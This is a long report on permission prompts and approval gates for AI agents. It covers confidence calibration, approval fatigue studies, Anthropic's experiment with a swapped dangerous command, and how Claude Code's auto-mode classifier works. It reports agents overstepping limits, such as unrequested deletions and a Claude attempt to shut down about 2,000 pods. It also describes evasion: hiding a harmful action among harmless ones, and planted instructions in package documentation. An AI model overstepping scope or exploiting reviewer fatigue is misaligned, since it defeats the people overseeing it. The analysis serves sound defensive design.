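The trained agent had already learned which tasks it usually failed, but it still couldn't reliably tell a good attempt from a bad one at the same task. In a second game, training helped it tell them apart in the first few steps, but the advantage disappeared over the full attempt.

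This is a serious limitation for approval requests. An operations agent trained this way might learn that clean-up tasks often go wrong, but not that it has picked the wrong volume this time, which is the warning the administrator needs.

A company would also need reliable outcomes to train on. It may not know for months whether a deletion was acceptable, whereas it can easily tell whether a game was won. The company could train on the administrator's approvals instead, but if the administrator approved everything, the agent would learn to report 100% confidence.

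### What people do with a displayed score

Even a good confidence score helps only if the reviewer responds to it sensibly. Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, asked 126 people which of three cities a photo showed. They made a first guess, saw an AI's suggestion with a confidence percentage, and then gave a final answer. The AI was right 70% of the time in every group, but its average stated confidence was 60%, 70% or 80%, depending on the group.

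| Average confidence shown | AI's suggestions adopted | Gain in accuracy after seeing them |
|---|---|---|
| 60% (too low) | 40% | 6.5 points |
| 70% (calibrated) | 57% | 11.9 points |
| 80% (too high) | 70% | 7.2 points |

An error of only ten points in either direction removed a large part of the benefit. People followed more wrong suggestions from the overconfident AI and rejected more correct ones from the underconfident AI. Most participants didn't notice the problem, and only 26% of those who saw inflated scores recognised that they were too high, even after a practice phase. Many of the gaps measured in agents are much larger than ten points.

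In a second experiment, the researchers told another 126 people whether the AI's scores were too high or too low, and gave them feedback on its answers. This time, 74% of those with the overconfident AI recognised its overconfidence, and people followed fewer wrong suggestions. But they also lost trust in its correct suggestions, so their final accuracy didn't improve significantly. Correcting a score before displaying it is probably better than displaying "90%" with a warning that the agent is overconfident.

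*Are You Really Sure?* (2024) found a similar trade-off in showing the AI's confidence at all. People who saw it accepted fewer wrong suggestions than people who saw only the suggestion, but they also rejected more correct ones. People found it extremely hard to reach the right decision when their own confidence and the AI's were both misleading. This could easily happen with "old-test", since the name might make the administrator as sure as the agent that nobody needs the volume.

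Added distrust may do less harm with permanent deletions than it did in these experiments, because an administrator can refuse a deletion without finding a better answer. It would still delay legitimate work.

### Percentages, words and ranges

Li, Yang and colleagues displayed only percentages, so their results don't show whether words or ranges would work better. Each has drawbacks that are clear without an experiment.

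Words such as "likely" avoid false precision, but one administrator might take "likely" to mean 60% and another 90%. Such words also hide differences that matter for dangerous actions. An agent could reasonably describe both 99% and 99.99% confidence as "almost certain", although the chance of a mistake is 100 times higher at 99%.

A range such as "70–95%" shows that the agent's estimate is uncertain. But if the agent invents the range the same way it invents a single number, the range may be just as unreliable. A range also takes longer to read, and a busy administrator may look only at the upper end.

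It would be better to base the range on what happened after similar reports. The notice could include the counts so that the administrator can see how much evidence there is: "Of the last 200 deletions that the agent rated above 90%, 10 were mistakes." That is an error rate of 5%, and the true rate is probably between about 3% and 9%. One mistake in 20 deletions is also 5%, but with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 24%.

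Such a record is only useful if the past deletions resemble the current one. Two hundred deletions of temporary files are little help in judging the deletion of a live storage volume. Someone also has to find out which past deletions were mistakes, including any the administrator approved.

### When to use a score

A low score can reasonably trigger a notice for an action that would otherwise run automatically. If the score is wrong, the notice interrupts the user unnecessarily, which is a problem if it happens too often. Halfway through the research tasks in *Last Step Matters*, a rule that flagged any task with confidence below 90% caught 96% of the eventual failures, but only 64% of the flagged tasks failed, compared with 62% of all tasks. The rule must have flagged roughly nine in ten tasks, so it was hardly better than flagging everything.

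Letting a high score cancel a notice is much riskier. Barkan and colleagues offered models a series of programming jobs that paid $1 for success and cost $1 for failure. The models could solve half of the jobs, so accepting all of them would earn nothing on average. The models made sensible decisions given their own estimates of success, but those estimates were too high, so they accepted too many jobs. Some, including several Claude Sonnet models, became more selective after seeing their failures, while GPT-4.1 barely changed. An agent with inflated confidence would skip notices for the same reason, even if it perfectly followed the company's rule for when to ask.

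For small, reversible actions, a company could skip the notice when the agent's confidence score is high, provided it has first rescaled the scores and tested them on its own tasks. In the earlier example of a reversible action with $5 at stake, asking was worthwhile only if the chance of a mistake was above 44%. A score that is off by ten points could still be good enough for most of those decisions.

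No score in these studies is nearly accurate enough to justify skipping the notice before a permanent deletion. With $20,000 at stake, the threshold was about a 1 in 9,000 risk that the deletion was unwanted. To be 95% confident that a given score carries a lower risk than that, a company would need to see about 27,000 comparable deletions with that score, none of them unwanted. Few companies delete that many live volumes, and those that do would have to check whether each deletion was wanted.

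A company can also show reviewers a confidence score that it doesn't use to decide when to send notices. The score is worth showing if it refers to a specific claim, the company has calibrated it against real outcomes, and it is noticeably lower for actions that turn out badly. Calibration alone isn't enough, because a reviewer learns nothing new from seeing "60%" on every notice.

If a score doesn't meet these conditions, the company should leave it out. This matters most for permanent actions, where an unfounded "98%" could persuade the administrator to skip the check that would have revealed the mistake. Showing the score only when it is low wouldn't fully solve the problem, because administrators would soon learn to read a missing score as a good one. For "old-test", the notice could say that nobody has checked which services use the volume.

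## Why reviewers stop reading

An administrator can click "allow" without reading a notice, even if it contains the right facts, honest reasons and a well-calibrated score. This is usually called approval fatigue, but people do it for several reasons, some of which have little to do with being tired.

### What makes people click "allow"

Habituation means responding less to something the more often it appears, whatever it contains. If every notice has the same box and two buttons, the one about "old-test" looks just like the 40 before it about temporary files. Salerno and colleagues interviewed a practitioner who had worried about permissions at first. After the agent kept requesting similar ones, the practitioner "stopped caring".

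People also learn how often warnings are justified. An administrator who has checked 50 notices and found nothing wrong has some evidence that the next one is harmless too. Redesigning the notice might interrupt a habit, but it wouldn't help this administrator for long, because they would soon find that the new notices are nearly always false alarms too.

Reviewers with automation bias approve requests because they trust the agent. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 31.8% of respondents said they watch an agent less closely once it has worked reliably several times. This effect is hard to separate from learning that the gate raises false alarms. When a request is harmless, the administrator learns both that the gate stops safe actions and that the agent proposes safe ones, and either is a reason to stop reading.

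Sometimes reviewers stop reading because they have too much to do. One interviewee said there was "no way" to go through all the permission requests. If workload is the only problem, the same person should read the requests carefully when they have less to do.

Finally, the reviewer wants to finish the task, and "allow" is the quickest way. Another interviewee said that having to click something every 10 seconds defeats the point of being faster. Hospital staff describe something similar in *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*. One clinician, who opens a patient's chart "with a very specific goal", said that updating an unrelated part of the record at that moment is not a priority. Reviewers can click "allow" for this reason at the first notice, whereas habituation needs repetition.

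#### An attempt to separate the causes

In most data these causes occur together, since people who see more alerts also tend to be busier and to see more false ones. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, tried to separate some of the causes using the records of 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York. Over three and a half years, these clinicians had received about 1.27 million reminders (for example, that a vaccine was due) and 326,000 drug alerts.

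For each additional reminder they received per visit, clinicians were 30% less likely to accept any one reminder, so three more would leave them about a third as likely to accept each. Acceptance was also 10% lower when the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient was five percentage points higher.

The number of patients and visits per year made no measurable difference, and clinicians didn't become less responsive to six newly launched reminders over time. These results count against the idea that people simply get tired, but they aren't conclusive. Visits per year is a crude measure of workload, and a clinician with an average year can still have very busy days. Ancker and colleagues also cite a study in which the response rate to a different alert, for recruiting patients into clinical trials, fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

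The results suggest that the main concerns for an approval gate are sending many requests during one task and repeating requests the administrator has already answered. However, medical reminders are not permission requests, and clinicians who received many reminders may have differed in other ways from those who received few.

### Hospitals, browsers and phones

The problem can be severe in intensive care. Drew, Harris and colleagues (2014), in *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, recorded every monitor alarm for 461 patients over one month. The monitors sounded 187 alarms per bed per day, or about one every eight minutes. Nurse scientists checked 12,671 alarms for abnormal heart rhythms and found that 88.8% were false. Even true alarms often needed no response. Of 168 true alarms for ventricular tachycardia, a dangerously fast heart rhythm, 93%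 were for episodes too short to treat.

Drew and colleagues also describe a patient's death in 2010. The monitor had sounded several low-heart-rate alarms before the patient's heart stopped, but nobody working on the unit remembered hearing them. Federal investigators concluded that alarm fatigue had contributed. According to *The influence of patient characteristics on the alarm rate*, the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, reported 98 alarm-related incidents for 2009 to 2012, 80 of which were fatal.

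Drug alerts are more like an approval gate, because they appear when a doctor orders a medicine and the doctor can override them. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* reports that staff at two Saudi hospitals overrode 95% of 4.4 million such alerts. *Clinical Decision Support Systems for Drug Allergy Checking* cites two large academic medical centres where the override rate for allergy alerts rose from 83.3% in 2004 to 87.6% in 2013.

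But overriding an alert can be the right decision. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* examined 496 overrides by the 62 primary care providers who overrode alerts most often, and classified 68.2% as appropriate. The other 158 exposed patients to risks such as a sharp fall in blood pressure. A high override rate therefore doesn't show whether people are ignoring good alerts or sensibly dismissing bad ones. Someone has to check individual cases to find out, and the same is true of a high approval rate for an agent's requests.

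Warnings on computers have a more mixed record. While developing Windows 7, Microsoft acknowledged in *User Account Control* the complaint that everyone just clicked "continue" on Windows Vista's permission pop-ups. But in *Alice in Warningland*, Akhawe and Felt found that browser warnings can work. They measured responses to more than 25 million warnings in Firefox and Chrome. Users clicked through only a tenth of Firefox's malware and phishing warnings and a quarter of Chrome's.

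Users clicked through a third of Firefox's warnings about SSL, which protects connections to websites, and 70.2% of Chrome's (WeLiveSecurity, 2013). The researchers suspected that Chrome's users were either ignoring valid warnings or getting tired of invalid ones. Such a large gap suggests that attention depends a lot on the warning itself, although the two browsers may also attract different users.

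Some people never start reading. *Android Permissions* (2012) describes a survey of 308 phone users and a laboratory study of 25. In each, only 17% of participants paid attention to the list of permissions when installing an app, and 42% of those in the laboratory didn't know that the permissions existed. Fatigue can't explain this for people who had never noticed the list. More likely, they had already chosen the app and wanted to use it.

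### How rare dangers produce false alarms

Suppose a busier version of the operations agent takes 1,000 actions a day instead of 1,000 a week, and two of them are still dangerous. If *b* is the base rate, *h* the share of dangerous actions that the gate catches, and *f* the share of safe actions that it wrongly flags, then

share of real notices = (*b* × *h*) / (*b* × *h* + (1 − *b*) × *f*)

If the gate sends a notice for every action, *h* and *f* are both 1, and the share equals the base rate, 0.2%. A filter that catches 90% of dangerous actions and flags 5% of safe ones would send an average of 1.8 real notices and 49.9 false alarms a day, so about 3.5% of its notices (1.8 / 51.7) would be real. The table also includes a filter with far fewer false alarms. Its last column uses 16.3 seconds, the median time people took with the conventional prompt in the experiment by Hossain and colleagues.

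| What the gate asks about | Notices per day | Real notices per day | Share that are real | Reading time per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every action | 1,000 | 2 | 0.2% | 4.5 hours |
| 90% of dangerous actions, 5% of safe ones | about 52 | 1.8 | 3.5% | 14 minutes |
| 90% of dangerous actions, 0.4% of safe ones | about 6 | 1.8 | 31% | 1.6 minutes |

Nearly all the improvement comes from reducing false alarms. If the filter in the middle row caught every dangerous action, the share of notices that are real would rise only from 3.5% to 3.9%.

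A false-alarm rate of 0.4% is achievable for coding work. In March, Anthropic reported that rate for Claude Code's automatic reviewer on 10,000 ordinary actions by its employees' agents. The reviewer also missed 17% of 52 real overeager actions. With those figures, about 29% of its notices would be correct. Its quick first check missed only 6.6% but flagged 8.5% of safe actions, so only about 2% of that check's notices would be correct.

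If the gate issues a notice for every action, there is a 37% chance that 500 notices in a row will be harmless. An administrator could read carefully for more than two hours, find nothing harmful, and reasonably conclude that the notices are a formality and give up on them.

At $20,000 per dangerous action, leaving a notice unread costs the company far more on average than reading it. But the administrator spends time reading every day and very rarely sees a loss, because clicking without reading has no bad consequences in 499 of 500 cases.

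If the agent became safer, the company's administrator would have even less reason to read each notice. Suppose it became ten times safer and took one dangerous action every five days. The filter in the last row would still send about four false alarms a day, and only about 4% of its notices would flag dangerous actions, down from 31%. The company would still be much better off overall.

### What Claude Code users approve

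Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports that users approved 97% of permission prompts. The figure in March was 93%. The increase could come from growing fatigue, more careful agents or a different way of counting.

A 97% approval rate, like the override rates that IMDA suggests tracking, doesn't by itself show that people have stopped reading. It matters whether the 3% of actions that users refuse includes the dangerous ones.

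Users rejected 39% of the plans Claude proposed, so they don't approve everything they see. Plans are usually written in ordinary language and concern something the user has an opinion about. They also probably need changes more often than single commands do, so users would reject more of them even if they read both equally carefully. Still, the difference makes it unlikely that developers are just too lazy to review anything.

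Many users avoid the prompts. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that bypasses permission checks, and 62% of users had either used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. By June, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that approves some shell commands in advance. Many of these rules allow any script in a language such as Python, which in practice allows almost everything. Automatic approval contributed to many of the cases of file damage that Zhong and colleagues collected.

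The users who find prompts most annoying have turned many of them off, and their rules have removed many routine requests. The 97% therefore covers only the remaining prompts, which should on average deserve more attention than those removed.

### One dangerous command

To find out whether people catch dangerous actions, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for what it described as a coding study. They used Claude Code in a test environment. The testers knew someone was evaluating them, but not that the study was about permission prompts.

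Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no damage. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved it, and Anthropic also gave the same commands to its automatic reviewer.

The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. The automatic reviewer blocked 937, or 89%. The published figures imply the following breakdown:

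| | Automatic reviewer blocked it | Automatic reviewer allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

People caught only 6 (5%) of the 116 commands that the automatic reviewer missed, compared with 15% of the commands it blocked. The commands it missed probably looked less alarming to everybody. Requiring both a person and the automatic reviewer to approve every command would have raised the share blocked from 89.0% to 89.6%.

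Testers also blocked a smaller share of the dangerous commands as a session went on, from about 17% early on to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The automatic reviewer's rate stayed the same.

#### How far to trust the result

The sample is large enough that chance can't explain the main result. The 95% interval for the testers' 13.6% runs from about 12% to 16%. The more serious doubt is whether the testers behaved like people doing their own work.

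The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had little to lose, and some may have guessed that nothing in the test environment could cause real damage. They also didn't know what the user wanted or which files mattered, and Wang and colleagues consider that knowledge the main advantage of a human reviewer. An administrator who remembers that payroll moved to "old-test" last month could catch a deletion that looks fine to an outsider. But the swapped commands were clearly dangerous, so a tester didn't need to know the project to refuse them. Knowing they were being watched should also have made the testers more careful than usual.

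Each tester saw only one dangerous prompt. That is realistic, since dangerous actions are rare, but it means the experiment can't show whether people become more careful after catching one, or whether those who caught it were attentive or just lucky.

The decline from 17% to 5% is less certain than the overall figure. Anthropic doesn't say how many testers were in each group or whether it chose the moment of the swap at random. People who reach 50 prompts may be those who click fastest, so some of the decline could reflect who they are rather than how long they had been working.

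The comparison with the automatic reviewer also lacks a false-alarm rate. A reviewer that blocked everything would have caught all 1,053 commands, so readers need to know how many safe commands each side blocked in the same sessions. The 0.4% figure from March makes it unlikely that the automatic reviewer did well just by blocking indiscriminately, but it comes from different work and an earlier version.

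Anthropic was also testing its own product and published the result in the announcement that made automatic review the default on most plans. The blogger Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, accepts that constant confirmation requests don't lead to safe behaviour, but notes that the automatic reviewer still let 11% of the commands through. He wants more independent confirmation, particularly of the company's separate claims about resisting planted instructions.

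Anthropic has some evidence from real use. It had a model rate the harm in sessions from May and June that its safety systems had flagged. Of these sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a live database, compared with 2.4% of those with automatic review. This only weakly supports the experiment's findings, because users chose their own mode and may have kept manual approval for riskier work.

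The company still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. The experiment measured a catch rate of 13.6% only for people clicking through dozens of prompts, so the recommendation makes sense if someone who sits down to review one important change reads far more carefully.

#### Fatigue is only part of it

Even early in a session, testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands. If all 1,053 testers had stayed as alert as they were at the start, they would have caught about 179 dangerous commands instead of 143, and would still have approved most of them.

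Some testers may have already had the habit from years of clicking through prompts in other software. That would also be a kind of fatigue, but a break or a shorter session wouldn't cure it. Others may not have understood the command, or may have trusted Claude from the start. All of them were there to complete a coding task, which gave them a reason to get past the prompt even if they weren't tired.

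People do better when judging requests is their main task. Half of the requests in the experiment by Hossain and colleagues were violations, and volunteers with a conventional prompt refused 45% of the violations. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 34 people without software backgrounds each approved or refused 18 actions by a simulated assistant. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, and people blocked 59.6% of those.

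Yan described every action in plain language, which probably helped. The studies also differ in their participants and in what counted as a bad action, so we can't tell from them how much of the gap comes from the base rate. And 59.6% is not very reassuring. Twelve of the 34 people let the assistant permanently delete an old work timesheet that nobody had asked it to touch.

The figures from Anthropic's experiment also suggest that a filter could prevent more harm than asking for approval of every action, even if it misses some dangerous ones. In ten days, the busy operations agent proposes 20 dangerous actions. If every action requires approval, the administrator is past the fiftieth prompt for most of each day and, at the testers' rate of 5%, would stop one of the 20. With the filter that flags 0.4% of safe actions, 18 of the 20 reach the administrator, among about six notices a day. At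 the early-session rate of 17%, the administrator would stop three of them, and 17 dangerous actions would still run.

### What developers say they do

Experiments with paid testers don't show how developers treat approvals in their own work. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents about how carefully they reviewed the agents' code and how often they approved seven types of action without close review.

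Of the 105 developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, as did 67% of the other developers. The difference could easily be due to chance. So a manager can't assume that a developer who reviews code carefully also reads permission requests.

The 61% may overstate the problem, because one type of action out of seven was enough for a respondent to be counted. For individual types, the share of all respondents ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or connected tools. Approving a familiar, low-risk action without close review can also be reasonable.

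A code reviewer has a finished list of changes and can come back to it later, whereas an approval request interrupts other work, and the developer has to predict what will happen. Developers who inspected such lists were less likely to approve destructive commands and three other sensitive types of action without scrutiny. Wu and colleagues suggest that this is because the lists give them something concrete to check. These developers may instead be more careful in general, but then careful code review as a whole should have shown the same association, and it didn't.

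Knowing about the risks didn't seem to make developers review more carefully. Among those who were aware of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who reported no such awareness. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, so it doesn't seem to be fully explained by heavy users both hearing about more incidents and approving more carelessly. Careless approval may also lead to incidents, which people then know about. Developers of safety-critical systems reported less careful approval than others for six of the seven types of action.

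The survey gives little support to rules that rely on awareness, as Article 14 of the EU's AI Act does for automation bias. This doesn't mean that awareness makes people careless. One practitioner whom Salerno and colleagues interviewed became more cautious after reading "horror stories" about agents.

Developers who gave their agents more freedom tended to approve more without close review, and they were no more likely to use other safeguards. Some may be watching the agent instead, since 57% of all respondents said they follow its output and step in when necessary. Watching lets them correct an agent that is slowly going in the wrong direction, but they are unlikely to step in fast enough to stop a deletion that takes nine seconds.

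Salerno and colleagues asked 107 practitioners how they handle permission requests. Only 47.7% said they read them carefully, while 33.6% said they skim and 20.6% approve by default. Asked about changes over time, 33.6% said they had become less careful, which the researchers think is probably an underestimate. They also warn that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue or a deadline, so a product shouldn't treat them as proof that the user wants the same answer next time.

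Both surveys rely on self-reported habits, and the answers are not always consistent. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 70.1% said they pay close attention to permissions, but at least a fifth of all respondents said this without also saying they read the requests carefully. The participants in both surveys were also volunteers, and Wu and colleagues discarded nearly two thirds of their submissions as incomplete, duplicated, too fast or otherwise suspicious.

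In the most encouraging answer, 76.6% said they check requests more carefully when the agent wants to write, delete or gain extra privileges. If people do this, they could skim routine requests and save their attention for dangerous ones, but they would have to spot the dangerous ones while skimming. An administrator might notice the word "delete" in the command for "old-test", but not if the agent had put the same deletion inside a script.

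## Reducing notices without missing the dangerous ones

A gate can spare the administrator's attention by sending fewer notices, but then nobody checks the actions it no longer asks about. Turan simulated this trade-off with the same 125 coding actions that served to test risk scores. The simulation treats attention as a limited supply. A reviewer judges the first *C* requests perfectly and then becomes less reliable with each one. The chance of catching a dangerous action at request number *n* is

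*r*(*n*) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, *n* − *C*))

With a capacity *C* of 25, this chance is 100% for the first 25 requests, 60% at request 45, and 20% from request 65 onwards.

Turan then varied how often the gate requires approval. Infrequent requests let dangerous actions run without review, while constant requests wear out the reviewer, so the best rate is somewhere in between.

| Reviewer's capacity | Best share of actions to ask about | Dangerous actions that pass at that share | Dangerous actions that pass if the gate asks about everything |
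|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Turan assumed the fatigue curve rather than measuring it on people, so the result shows that extra notices could make a system less safe, but not that they do, or that 64% is the right share for anyone. The reviewer in the model also starts out perfect, whereas Anthropic's testers blocked only about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session. Because 83 of the 125 actions were dangerous, the gate could not drop many requests without dropping dangerous ones, but ordinary work has far more harmless requests to drop.

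It is also unclear which requests are dangerous. Turan had a language model play three different reviewers and label the actions, and the reviewers' agreement score was only 0.52. The "pragmatic" reviewer labelled 87 actions safe and the "cautious" one 45, so a system that asked for approval of every action not labelled safe would send 38 requests with the pragmatic reviewer's labels and 80 with the cautious one's.

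Attackers could exploit a tired reviewer by hiding one harmful action among many harmless ones. In the simulation, when a gate required approval for about 88% of routine actions, such an attack succeeded 40% of the time after 50 harmless actions. A gate that required approval for about 26% resisted such attacks until about 100. But requiring fewer approvals can also let harmful actions through without review. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026), which also assumed reviewer fatigue in its simulation, tested a gate that required approval only for payment amounts and new payees. Attacks succeeded in 31% of sessions, mostly through actions that no longer needed approval.

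### Fewer prompts and the same approvals

People may not judge the remaining prompts any better. Yan's experiment had three groups. The 34 people in the first group approved or refused every action. For the second group, a model allowed 8 of the 18 actions and left the participant to decide the other 10, which included all seven that went beyond the user's request. The third group wrote standing rules beforehand, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing something, deleting something, and reading private information.

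| | Approving every action | Screening by a model | Standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Prompts per person | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Unrequested actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Time spent on decisions and rules | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |

With screening, 70% of the prompts were about unrequested actions, compared with 39% when people saw everything. Yet people blocked slightly fewer of the unrequested actions. The difference could be chance, but there is no sign that fewer, more relevant prompts helped.

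The study took about 11 minutes, so there was probably little fatigue for screening to prevent. Some participants may also have liked the extra help. In the screening group, 37 of 44 let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, although nobody had asked it to. Sending fewer notices doesn't stop reviewers from approving an action when they have read the request and think the action is a good idea.

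The standing rules did worst, mainly because people avoided deciding in advance. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, then approved two thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about. Of the 148 unrequested actions that ran, only 15 ran under an "allow" rule. Yan later added some participants to this group without random assignment, which makes the comparison less certain.

### How Claude Code's automatic reviewer works

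Claude Code's auto mode goes further and replaces most approval prompts with an automatic reviewer. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), as of 12 November, interactive sessions on every plan started in this mode, while sessions launched by another program still started with manual approval.

Anthropic describes three routes for a tool call:

1. Tools that cannot change anything, such as reading and searching files, run at once. So do calls that match a narrow rule the user has written, such as "allow running code formatters".
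2. Edits to files inside the project also run at once, because the user can review them later through version control, which records every change.
3. Everything else goes to a classifier, including shell commands, web requests and the starting of sub-agents.

Auto mode ignores user rules that would allow any script to run, since those would let the most dangerous commands skip the classifier.

The classifier works in two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no and errs towards blocking. The second reviews whatever the first flagged, and reasons before it decides. Its instructions are to judge a command by what it would do rather than how it looks. If the agent writes a script and then runs it, for example, the classifier should judge the script. It should also treat anything the agent chose by itself as unauthorised until the user says otherwise.

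When the classifier blocks a call, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer way without working around the block. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. If no user is present, the program ends.

In the disk-space case, the administrator asked for space but never named a volume, so the classifier should block the deletion of "old-test". The agent might then compress old log files instead, and the administrator would never receive a notice. If the deletion would have been harmless, the false alarm makes the agent try again but doesn't interrupt a person. However, if the classifier allows a dangerous action, the error is worse than under manual approval because no person gets a chance to catch it.

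A refusal does not always mean that the agent should find another way. Salerno and colleagues ask what "deny" means when an agent can do the same thing by a different route. Someone who refuses a deletion may object to the command or to losing the data, and the agent is free to look for another method only if the objection is to the command.

#### How often it is wrong

The classifier's false-alarm rate of 0.4% in March is more certain than its miss rate of 17%, which comes from only 52 cases. The true miss rate could plausibly be between about 8% and 30%. The classifier also missed 5.7% of 1,000 invented attempts to leak data.

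In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to the action. One user had said "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or set of proposed code changes), and the classifier treated this as permission for a force-push, a command that can overwrite shared history. Approval prompts are meant to check whether the user wants the action, so this weakness matters in a classifier that replaces them.

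Anthropic has since improved the classifier. It reports that Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, attacked the classifier with invented cases, and that the classifier's miss rate on them fell from 12% to 7% after changes. The classifier has also stopped some serious accidents at Anthropic. In one, Claude tried to shut down processes across about 2,000 pods (groups of running programs) and had queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs on hundreds of graphics processors.

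Auto mode also did better in the comparison of real sessions, with serious unrequested harm in 2.4% against 6.3%. But the comparison covers only sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, so it doesn't show how common harm is across all sessions. If those systems flag more harmless sessions in auto mode, for instance because the sessions are longer, the share with serious harm would be smaller even if accidents were just as common. This could also explain why harm was less frequent in auto mode at every level of severity.

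#### Objections to relying on it

Willison worries most about planted instructions. In his example, the documentation of an outside software package includes an instruction to fetch some model files before running the tests. The program that fetches them is malicious and sends the user's data to an attacker. The command looks like ordinary preparation, and he can't see how any version of auto mode could stop it. He would rather find ways to run agents without access to data or tools that could do harm.

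Anthropic's evidence on planted instructions is a weak measure of what the classifier adds, because the models themselves resisted nearly all of the attacks. In tests by an outside company, Trajectory Labs, none of 720 attacks succeeded against Claude models in auto mode. But with no permission checks at all, only 0.09% succeeded against Anthropic's latest models, which is less than one in 720.

Automatic reviewers did much worse in an independent test of unclear requests. In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran three coding agents on deliberately ambiguous tasks, such as deleting old files from a range of experiments without being told whose files they could delete. The reviewers approved 13 of 24 out-of-scope actions in Claude Code (54%), 28 of 35 in Qwen Code (80%) and 78 of 84 in Codex (93%). They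 also blocked 10% to 37% of in-scope actions.

These rates are not comparable with the 17% from March. For 132 of the 143 out-of-scope actions, the rule that made them wrong appeared neither in the user's request nor in anything the agent had read. No reviewer could have worked out the rule from the conversation, though a person who knew whose files they were might have refused. The test therefore shows more about how often a request leaves out information the reviewer needs than about poor judgement.

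Stronger models did not solve this. Claude Opus 5.5 declined to give a verdict in the second stage every time, and Claude Code treats a missing verdict as a block. Misses therefore fell from 10 of 24 to 1, but wrongful blocks on another set of 224 permitted actions rose from 23 to 134.

Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes themselves. In March, it wrote that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who actually checks every action. A company could use auto mode for the operations agent's routine work and still require the administrator to approve every permanent deletion.

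### Agreeing on the limits first

Yang and colleagues then added the missing rule to each request, such as that the agent may delete only files that belong to both the user and a certain project. They showed the same reviewers the same actions again.

| Product | Out-of-scope actions approved, before → after | Permitted actions blocked, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% → 8% | 42% → 2% |
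| Codex | 92% → 20–26% | 10% → 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% → 20% | 29% → 2% |

Both kinds of error fell, even though a stricter gate normally produces more false alarms. The agents benefited even more than the reviewers. When the three agents repeated all 128 tasks with the rules in the request, none proposed an out-of-scope action.

One fairly clear cause of some remaining errors is missing context. A command to cancel a job may contain only the job's number, while the job's owner appears in the output of an earlier search. In a comparison across several models, reviewers who had the rules but not those outputs missed 60% of out-of-scope cancellations, compared with 4% when they also saw the outputs. Claude Code's classifier never sees tool outputs, which helps protect it against planted instructions but makes it somewhat less accurate. A gate could avoid this tradeoff by looking up the job's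 owner itself and passing only that fact to the reviewer.

Codex's reviewer sometimes approved actions that it had judged to lack authorisation. In one run, it approved 16 of the 30 actions that it rated as poorly authorised and medium-risk, usually because it judged their effects to be small or reversible. A company that wants its limits enforced should block any action that lacks authorisation, even if its effects seem small or reversible.

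These results are a good argument for **approving a plan once**, provided the plan states its limits. Wu and colleagues suggest that agents confirm the goal and scope before starting, instead of asking only about individual actions. People also seem to engage with plans, since Claude Code users reject them far more often than single commands. For the disk-space task, the agent could ask at the start, "May I delete storage volumes, or only compress and remove log files?" If the administrator chose the second option, the gate could block every volume deletion without sending a notice.

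The limits users set will be less complete than those in the experiment, which the researchers took from the benchmark's answer key. An administrator might say "only unused volumes" and forget that payroll uses one of them. When asked to write rules in advance, Yan's participants mostly avoided firm ones. Limits for one task are probably easier to set than rules for all future deletions, particularly if the agent drafts them for the person to correct, but Yang and colleagues did not test how users would supply them.

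#### Learning from past choices

A program could also infer a user's rules from earlier decisions. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues asked 205 people which personal data an assistant could share in imagined situations. Their model predicts a person's choices from that person's earlier answers and those of similar people. Its accuracy was 85.1% overall and 94.4% on the cases where its confidence was highest. With no history for a user, its accuracy was 66.9%, and one to four earlier queries raised this by 10.8%.

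That is accurate enough to suggest a default for sharing a postal address, but not to decide about deletions. An error rate of 5.6%, or about 1 in 18, is far above the threshold of about 1 in 9,000 for asking an attentive reviewer about "old-test". The study also measured what people said they would share, in situations with no real consequences.

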